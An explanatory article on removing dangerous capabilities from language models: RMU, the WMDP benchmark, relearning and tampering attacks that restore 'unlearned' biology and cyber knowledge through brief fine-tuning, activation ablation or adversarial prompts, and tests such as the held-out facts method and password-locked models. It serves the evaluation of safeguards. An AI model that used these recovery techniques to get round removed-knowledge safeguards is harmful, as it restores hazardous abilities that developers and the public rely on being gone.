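# Removing capabilities from language models so that fine-tuning does not restore them

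## What capability removal is and how it is tested

Capability removal means changing a language model so that it loses one ability and keeps the others. Developers most want to remove dangerous abilities, such as giving detailed help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the strict sense, removal means that the ability is absent from the model, and anyone who wants it back has to teach it again. Most methods that developers apply to a finished model only stop the ability from showing, and a short round of further training restores it.

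A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the preceding text. Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining. The model processes billions or trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next tokens more probable. The loss measures prediction error. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of text. It takes much less computation than pretraining because the model has already learned most of what it needs.

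Researchers specify the ability they want to remove with a set of examples called the forget set, and what the model should keep with another called the retain set. Much of the published work removes harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology, because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show a measurable dangerous ability.

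### Refusal, suppression and removal

Suppose a developer has pretrained a model on English and Korean text and wants a version that can't use Korean. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) uses this set-up as a test bed. The easiest step is to train the model to refuse every Korean prompt. The model can still read and write Korean, though, and a cleverly worded prompt may get it to do so.

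Suppression goes further. The developer changes the weights until the model gives Korean text a very low probability and produces nonsense when it tries to write Korean. The model appears to have lost the language, but fine-tuning it on a few pages of Korean makes it fluent again, with vocabulary and grammar that those pages don't contain. The weights must therefore still have held most of the language. After a true removal, the same pages would teach the model no more than they would teach a model trained only on English.

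Unlearning refers to any method that tries to take knowledge or an ability out of a trained model, whether or not it succeeds. So far, these methods have mostly achieved suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them and sorted their effects into three levels: behavioural suppression, a weakening of the model's internal representations of the topic, and "true forgetting", defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the families of methods it reviewed reached true forgetting. The middle level matters because removal comes in degrees, and a method can do real damage to the stored knowledge but still leave enough for a quick recovery.

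Rathi and Radford attribute the difficulty to how models acquire abilities. Pretraining instils them more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly makes them easier for people to use. Training that discourages an ability therefore tends to leave it in the model. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an ability is gone. Lee and colleagues trained a model to match almost perfectly the outputs of one that had never seen the forget set, but the trained model still relearned the forgotten material much faster than the one it imitated.

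### Who could undo a removal

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that a developer cannot recall one after release. Users can also fine-tune its safeguards away. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Removing safeguards no longer takes much expertise. In a case study from GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a non-expert in biology, helped by a coding agent, undid the data-filtering safeguard of a genome model in one weekend. These risks create a demand for tamper resistance, which is the amount of deliberate change to its weights that a model withstands before a safeguard fails. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering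 in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats tamper resistance as the condition that any open-weight safeguard has to meet.

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gains the same powers over it. Developers of closed models often screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers, but the thief has no reason to run them. A customer with fine-tuning access has less control. Some developers fine-tune the model themselves on examples that customers upload, so the customer never holds the weights, and the developer can inspect the examples or limit their number. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) names both open release and fine-tuning interfaces as settings that tests of unlearning may have to cover.

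All this bears on how a developer argues that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument:

- inability: the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: it cannot do so given the control measures around it;
- trustworthiness: it could do great harm but behaves well;
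- deference: credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. This is at best evidence that the model is trustworthy, and only with the weights as the developer left them. A developer who argues inability makes a more robust claim, that the system is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The developer then does not need to predict what the system or its users will attempt.

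The sample claims in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) show why the difference matters. If a system has a harmful ability but operates under restrictions, the developer must also promise that nobody will modify it to get round them or steal the weights. Neither promise is necessary if the system is incapable "regardless of how it is modified or used". However, the example supports this stronger claim with evidence that alignment training enforces refusals, the kind of safeguard that fine-tuning removes. Capability removal supports the claim better, but only up to a stated amount of fine-tuning, because enough training can teach a model nearly anything.

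### The relearning attack and the oracle model

The usual test of removal is a relearning attack, in which the tester fine-tunes the treated model on material from the forget set and measures how much of the ability comes back. This measurement is called the elicited forget performance, and the developer wants it to be low. Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They report the result from the rate that recovers the most ability, since a real attacker would also try several.

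*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a typical small attack. The tester trains the model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, up to a maximum of 500 steps. Only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, are trained, and the original weights stay fixed. Every model in the comparison gets the same attack, because otherwise a difference between two removal methods might only reflect a difference between the attacks. According to the paper, a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so the results rank the models at this budget but do not establish an absolute level of robustness.

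Other tests set a target and measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach it. Rathi and Radford fine-tune a treated model until its loss on medical text equals that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. For each model, they choose the learning rate that reaches this target soonest. This is a stricter test than fixing the amount of fine-tuning, because the attack continues until it succeeds.

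Fine-tuning on forget-set material is an ambiguous test on its own, because it uncovers what the weights still hold but also teaches the material afresh. To separate the two effects, researchers compare the treated model with an oracle model, which they train from scratch without the unwanted data. The oracle never learned the material, so anything it gains during the attack is newly learned. If the treated model recovers no faster than the oracle, the removal was as good as never having learned the material. If it recovers faster, the gap gives some idea of how much was left in the weights.

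Lee and colleagues define the oracle as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. They could come close to this because Korean and English text are easy to tell apart. Nobody can find every passage that teaches virology in a web-sized corpus, so in realistic domains a model trained on imperfectly filtered text has to stand in for the oracle. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power than their test allows could partly recover the capability even from filtered models.

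Researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company wants the model it would have had if it had never trained on them. In that setting, the forget set and the retain set together make up the whole training set. In capability removal, the forget set only illustrates an ability, and its examples need not have been in the training data.

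A model can meet either aim without meeting the other. Perfectly undoing the effect of fifty virology papers would fully meet the privacy standard, but the model would probably lose very little of its knowledge of virology, because thousands of other papers taught it the same things. A model that knows no virology may still recite a stranger's address. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because it involves specific, identifiable data points. They also raise a problem specific to capabilities, which is that a model might reconstruct a removed one by recombining harmless knowledge that it was right to keep. An oracle model could do the same, so the removal would pass a comparison with the oracle even though the developer's model was still dangerous.

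### Four criteria, and two ways to state a budget

Roland and colleagues list eight competing objectives for capability removal, including inference cost, memory and implementation complexity, and say that no single number can replace them. Four criteria matter most when comparing removal methods.

- Elicited forget performance at a stated budget. Without the budget the figure means little, since almost any safeguard survives a weak enough attack.
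- Retained performance. The fields next to the forget set deserve separate measurement, because they usually suffer first. A method can leave general English untouched and still damage biology on its way to removing medicine.
- Cost relative to pretraining. Unlearning a finished model usually takes a small fraction of the original training. Filtering the data requires a decision before pretraining starts, or else a second pretraining run.
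- The trend with model size. Researchers test most methods on models far smaller than the ones that worry anybody, so the direction of change matters as much as the result at any one size.

The trend depends on whether the attacker's budget is stated as an absolute amount, in tokens or dollars, or as a share of what the developer spent on pretraining. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the two measures give opposite trends. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the fifth of their pretraining text that a classifier ranked as most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step to increase the loss on some of the removed text, a technique called gradient ascent. They did this at four model sizes and counted how many tokens of biomedical papers an attacker needed to bring each model to the medical loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. The shares below assume 20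 pretraining tokens per parameter, or weight, roughly what Glarou and Jaggi used.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens to undo filtering plus suppression | Share of pretraining | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% | 0.13 million | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% | 0.12 million | 0.0027% |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% | 0.12 million | 0.0012% |
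| 1,030 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

Counted in tokens, the combined safeguard became more than five times as hard to undo between the smallest model and the largest. As a share of pretraining it became easier to undo, though the decline is uneven. The reason is simple arithmetic: the pretraining data grew ninefold, faster than the attack. (The largest model also had a weaker suppression setting than the others, so the last row is not strictly comparable.)

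Token counts and dollar costs can also move in opposite directions. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so undoing filtering alone cost about seven times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, even though it took fewer tokens. All of these costs are trivial at this scale.

The length of the attack can also change how methods compare. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed model's performance on medical questions converged with that of a model trained with single medical tokens filtered and no suppression.

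The attack's share of pretraining also depends on how experimenters scale the training data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data and found that the share fell as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same 315 billion tokens and found that the share rose with model size. The two results may reflect different kinds of model, but the different data budgets would make them diverge anyway.

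Roland and colleagues use the same amount of attack data for every model size, 512 sequences or about half a million tokens for each forget domain. Based on their training mixture, this is about a fifth of the domain's training text for their 50-million-parameter model and about 0.2% for their 5-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that larger models appear more robust in such a test partly because the attack is smaller relative to their training text.

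Whether a given attacker would be put off depends on the absolute amount of training the attack requires. That amount as a share of the developer's pretraining is more useful for extrapolating to larger models. If 0.01% held for a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 2 billion tokens of suitable text, which would be hard to find in some fields. If the share keeps falling as models grow, the attacker would need less.

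### Compute ratio and compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later, so a gap of 0.1 may stand for a little training or a great deal. Roland and colleagues, whose removal method is called GRAM, convert losses into amounts of training instead. They take a baseline model of the same size, trained on all the data, and record its loss on each domain about a hundred times during training. To these points they fit a curve L(s), which gives the baseline's loss after s steps. The inverse curve, L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss. The compute ratio (CR) of a model M on a dataset D is then

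CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good on that domain as the fully trained baseline. A ratio of 0.1 means it is as good as the baseline was a tenth of the way through training. The developer wants a ratio of at least 1 on the retain set and as low a ratio as possible on the forget set.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline's loss on virology text after s training steps is L(s) = 2 + 4s^(−1/4), and that it trains for 10,000 steps. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so its final loss is 2 + 4/10 = 2.4. A model trained on filtered data ends with a loss of 2.8 on the same text. The baseline reached that loss when 4s^(−1/4) = 0.8, so the fourth root of s is 5 and s = 625. The compute ratio is 625/10,000 = 0.0625.

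The tester then runs a relearning attack, which lowers the filtered model's loss to 2.5. Solving 4s^(−1/4) = 0.5 gives s = 8^4 = 4,096, so the ratio after the attack is 0.41. The attack has closed three quarters of the gap in loss, from 0.4 to 0.1, but the filtered model is still only as good as the baseline was at 41% of its training.

Suppose a second model, unlearned after pretraining, also starts at 2.8, so this measure doesn't distinguish it from the filtered model before the attack. The same attack brings the second model to 2.42, which corresponds to step 8,227 and a ratio of 0.82. The filtered model serves as the oracle, so its ratio of 0.41 shows how much the attack can teach a model that never learned the subject. The second model's extra recovery suggests that unlearning had only suppressed its knowledge of the subject.

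The invented curve levels off at a loss of 2. Roland and colleagues fit a curve without such a floor, so that any positive loss corresponds to some step and a model that beats the baseline gets a finite ratio above 1.

Rathi and Radford express the same idea as the inverse ratio, compute slowdown. This is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the removed domain. In the example, the filtered model took 10,000 steps to reach the performance the baseline had after 625, a slowdown of 16. After the attack, the slowdown is about 2.4. Published values of the two measures are not exact reciprocals because Roland and colleagues follow a single baseline model through its training, while Rathi and Radford estimate the matching compute from a line through baseline models of different sizes.

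The slowdown seriously overestimates how much training an attack would take, because an attacker fine-tunes on virology alone, while the baseline trains on virology mixed with much other text. Each removable domain made up 0.25% of the training mixture that Roland and colleagues used. At that rate, the baseline in the invented example saw only about nine batches' worth of virology between step 625 and step 4,096.

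## RMU and the WMDP benchmark: unlearning that brief fine-tuning reverses

Much of the work on removing dangerous knowledge from finished models starts from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. RMU brought scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the level of guessing. Within a year, two other groups had restored most of the biology score with very little fine-tuning.

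### What the questions stand in for

Directly testing whether a model could help build a weapon would require questions and answers that are dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing knowledge into three levels and basing WMDP on the middle one. The lowest level is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what ransomware is. The middle level includes expert virology and the skills for finding flaws in software. The highest level is direct instructions, such as a recipe for smallpox.

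Each WMDP question concerns a precursor, neighbour or component of more hazardous knowledge. For example, research that makes pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new viruses, and a payload and its trigger mechanism are components of a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues expected that a model that lost the knowledge these questions cover would also lose much of the more hazardous knowledge. They tested this on a private set of questions too hazardous to release and found that unlearning the public material lowered scores there too, which is the best evidence that the benchmark works as a proxy.

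Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They based them on threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. Two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more specialists screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

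Every WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that an attacker needs, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Inferring a lack of knowledge from a low score is safe for an ordinary model, but a model can also score badly because something prevents it from using what it knows.

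### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to later layers, while its activations on other text stay as they were.

The developer first keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer, ℓ. The developer also draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Write h_new(t) for the activations of the model in training at layer ℓ on token t, and h_old(t) for those of the frozen copy. The loss has two terms:

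L_forget = average over tokens t of forget text of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t of retain text of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term is small when every token of hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, where c sets the vector's length. The second term penalises drift from the original activations on ordinary text, and α sets its importance relative to the first. Training adjusts only the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory.

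Suppose that activations consisted of just two numbers, and that the original model represented some virology term as (1, −2). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 50, RMU pushes this towards (30, 40), a vector about 22 times as long and in a different direction. The later layers learned in pretraining to process vectors like the first one, and they can extract little information from the second. RMU does not change those later layers, so whatever they store about virology is still there.

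RMU is not trained on the WMDP questions. For biology, the forget set consists of the scientific papers that the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from GitHub, the code-hosting site, that another language model had rated as detailed offensive material. Li and colleagues collected matching retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but used general Wikipedia articles instead because they found that RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Similar text made the model relearn what RMU was removing, which in hindsight was an early sign of how easily RMU could be reversed.

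### The original scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models and used two standard tests to measure how much general ability each retained. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of ten.

| Model (scores before → after RMU) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
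| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The three older unlearning methods that they tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. The best of them still left the biology score at 43.8%, and it cut the conversation score to 1.43. RMU also did about as well on the larger models as on the smallest, at least before any attack. (Rathi and Radford later found that it withstood less fine-tuning as models grew.)

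Average scores don't show the damage to subjects close to the target. Li and colleagues report detailed scores for an earlier version of the method, which they called CUT. On Zephyr-7B, it barely changed accuracy in college biology, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but lowered accuracy in ordinary virology from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. In a trial on harmless subjects, unlearning law lowered accuracy in the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, while unlearning physics lowered accuracy in mathematics by only about one point. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

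The researchers also tested whether the knowledge had survived. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed after 2,500 against the version that had undergone unlearning. The Center for AI Safety, in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

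Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned a CUT-treated model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that the method did not reduce the risk from open-weight models.

### Restoring the score with ten unrelated examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked how little fine-tuning would reverse unlearning, and whether the fine-tuning text had to concern the removed subject. They used the version of Zephyr-7B released by RMU's developers and, for comparison, trained two more versions of the same model. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less probable. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which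 is ordinary safety training, to make the model prefer refusing over answering. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the WMDP retain set for biology. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

| Treatment | Biology score before the attack | After ten retain-set examples | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
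| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. The attack lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than two points. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set worked about as well against RMU, giving a score of 62.4%.

The rise from 29.9% to 61.6% on 1,273 questions means about 400 more correct answers. Fine-tuning on virology passages might have taught the model the subject afresh, but these ten passages were on other topics. The answers must have been in the weights already, suppressed until the fine-tuning let the model output them again. This argument doesn't need an oracle model for comparison, since nobody would expect a model that had never learned virology to pick up 400 answers from ten passages about something else.

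"Unrelated" needs some qualification. The retain set consists of general biology papers, with the hazardous topics screened out by keyword, so its passages resemble the removed material in vocabulary and style even though they don't contain the answers. This may explain why so few passages were enough. RMU damages the model's performance on virology as a whole, so it probably also disrupts the model's activations on related biology. Training the model to predict such text would then push it to stop disrupting those activations, which would also improve its answers to the hazardous questions.

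If fine-tuning on unrelated text restores a capability, the capability was still in the model. If it doesn't, the capability may be gone, or the suppression may just be stronger. NPO looked like the better method after fine-tuning on ten examples, and Łucki and colleagues reported "signs of deep unlearning". But fine-tuning on a thousand retain-set examples fully restored the score under all three treatments, and NPO had also lowered the MMLU score by six points. Fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and then testing the model on others is a stronger test that relies on the same logic.

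Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without changing any weights. When they cancelled one direction in the activations at each layer, the RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already reached 54.2% by cancelling a single direction throughout the model. This is to be expected, because the loss function pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same vector.

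It also shows why the original probes were misleading. Łucki and colleagues used a similar method to read answers from the RMU model's activations, and they too got close to chance, 31.8% at the best layer. RMU scrambles the activations, so anyone who probes them may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. The automated prompt search had failed because the scrambling interferes with the search too. After Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, it found an opening text that raised the biology score to 53.9%. Shankar and colleagues point out that no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method.

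Some of these prompts let the model hold a conversation again, but its answers about hazardous topics were often wrong and overconfident, which counts in RMU's favour. A recovered multiple-choice score is good evidence that knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that an attacker would get useful help.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that various methods had trained to forget the WMDP cybersecurity material. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. The methods that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a trigger in the input, in this case text about cybersecurity.

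The details come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking them to choose a letter. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

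### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Łucki and colleagues studied one base model and two unlearning methods, so their result might not have held for others. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods, including RMU, to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during training with each method and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65 models.

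The unlearning used very little data. Each method used 1,600 passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia, none longer than 512 tokens. That is at most 1.6 million tokens, about a ten-millionth of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to pretrain the model.

Che and colleagues ranked the methods by a score that subtracts the drop in general ability from the drop in WMDP accuracy, then divides by how far the original model's WMDP accuracy was above chance. A score of 1 means that the model performs at chance on WMDP and has lost no general ability. For RMU, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, and the original model was 0.45 above chance, so the score was 0.38/0.45, or 0.84. The best method, representation rerouting, scored 0.96.

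They then attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts. Of the other six, two altered the model's activations and four altered its weights, either by fine-tuning or by deleting some of them. Each attack had to work for any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing particular answers.

The untreated model scored 70% on the biology questions, and the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest prompt attack raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%, while the strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues report that 16 steps could undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Even the small attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* allows up to 500 steps.

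The exception was TAR, which was designed to resist fine-tuning and stayed at 36%. But this version of TAR had nearly destroyed the model's ability to converse, lowering its MT-Bench score from 7.8 to 1.2.

The ranking before the attacks predicted the outcome poorly. Representation rerouting, which had the best combined score, rose from 26% to 66%. RMU also started at 26% but reached 57%, the lowest figure among the models that could still hold a conversation. The attacks recovered about 70% of the accuracy RMU had removed, less than Łucki and colleagues recovered, though the base model and the attacks were different. RMU resisted the attacks somewhat better than the other methods in this comparison, but it did not remove the capability.

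### The case for RMU behind an interface

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, where an attacker can send prompts or fine-tune the model through the developer's interface but never holds the weights. The developer can apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it, so an attack that restores the knowledge in 16 steps achieves little in this setting. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their attackers more access than Li and colleagues had assumed.

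Within that scenario, the fine-tuning results do not refute the method, but they mean the developer would have to repeat the unlearning after every fine-tuning job, including harmless ones. Inspecting customers' uploads for dangerous material would not be enough, because it won't catch ten passages of ordinary biology. A customer who fine-tuned a model for legitimate virology would lose much of what they had paid for. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original model instead, which requires the developer to verify who those users are and what they intend.

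In safety-case terms, this is an argument from control, so it fails if someone steals the weights. Che and colleagues also give developers of closed models a reason to care about fine-tuning attacks. Developers can't test against prompts that nobody has invented yet, but in these experiments fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so the amount it recovers can serve as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve.

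### Recovery by prompts alone

The reply also assumes that an unlearned model will withstand its users' prompts. In November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research post by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), reported that changed questions and strategic prompts could recover facts that standard tests had counted as forgotten. The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Experimenters fine-tune a model on these facts and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned the facts from that fine-tuning. The model tested was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the unlearning methods included RMU, according to 何 (2026) in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*.

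Several of the methods scored above 0.91 on forget quality, TOFU's own measure. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, so a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. The Microsoft team then tried eight families of adversarial prompts and had another language model judge how much each response leaked. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning.

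These figures look much worse for unlearning than the results of Che and colleagues, whose prompt attacks raised RMU's biology score only from 26% to 34%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the Microsoft team counted any response with a leakage score above 0.2 as a success, including partial leaks. The team also tested a small set of facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, which is closer to the privacy problem than to removing a whole field of knowledge. The form of the question mattered as well. The most effective family of prompts reportedly succeeded 86.6% of the time, while multiple-choice prompts were the least effective, at 45% to 70%. WMDP contains only multiple-choice questions, so a low score may understate what a user could get from the model by asking in another way.

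## The held-out facts test: whether the knowledge is still in the weights

A relearning attack that trains on forbidden text may teach a capability afresh instead of uncovering it. The usual remedy is to compare the result with an oracle model, but someone has to pretrain that model. Łucki and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning on retained material. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues raised image classifiers' accuracy on forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100% by fine-tuning on the retain set alone. A failed attack of this kind proves little, however, because retained text may never trigger the suppression that the attack has to undo.

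*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) unlearns a set of unrelated facts, fine-tunes the model on some of them, and tests it on the others. The fine-tuning doesn't teach the test answers. For example, a model can't work out when Pac-Man came out from learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If accuracy on the held-out facts returns anyway, the weights must still have contained them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) had already set a similar rule for its attacks, that the fine-tuning data must give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger can fine-tune on hundreds of the unlearned facts without breaking that rule because the facts are independent.

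### How the test works

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking whether the weights would differ if the fact were different. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, and all the training text said so. After a complete removal, the weights would be the same as in the real world, apart from random variation in training. Write Y for the answer to the question, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

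I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that has lost the founding date can still rule out the year 1200.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V. They make the model unlearn both parts, fine-tune it on T, and measure its accuracy on V. They call this attack retraining on T (RTT). It should work whenever one mechanism suppresses all the facts, because training the model to state the facts in T weakens that mechanism and so brings back the facts in V too.

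Earlier experiments gave some reason to expect this. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to show some abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often unlocked an ability completely. It could also unlock other abilities locked behind the same password, or even behind different passwords.

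In a hypothetical example, two developers unlearn the same 500 independent facts from the same model. Each fact is tested with four answer options, and 400 of the facts are in T and 100 in V. One developer has removed the facts and the other has only hidden them, but both models score 25 out of 100 on V, which is the score expected from guessing.

| Correct answers | Original model | Model that lost the facts | Model that hides them |
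|---|---|---|---|
| V, before fine-tuning on T | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| T, after fine-tuning on T | 396 | 392 | 395 |
| V, after fine-tuning on T | 82 | 26 | 76 |
| Recovery rate | 100% | 32% | 93% |

Both models learn T easily, so their scores on T don't measure removal, but their scores on V differ. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides a model's accuracy on V after the attack by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. Guessing inflates this rate, so a model that knows none of the facts still gets about 30% here. A model that had lost half of the facts would score about 54% on V, a recovery rate of 65%.

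### What came back

Deeb and Roger built four sets of facts:

- Years: events of the 20th century and their dates. The wrong options can lie close to the right one, such as 1971, 1973 and 1978 for Juan Carlos I.
- MMLU: general-knowledge questions, grouped into ten categories that share little information. Five categories supply T and V, and the other five serve as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP.
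- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which the model first has to learn through fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set; and random incorrect answers, which trains the model on false versions of each fact. They used plain statements for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the final test. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 628 facts for up to six passes and tested it on 157 others. They tried six learning rates and reported the best result.

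On the three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. In the invented example, 88% would be 72 correct answers, or 83% of the original model's margin over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions had dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered much of the accuracy on Years.

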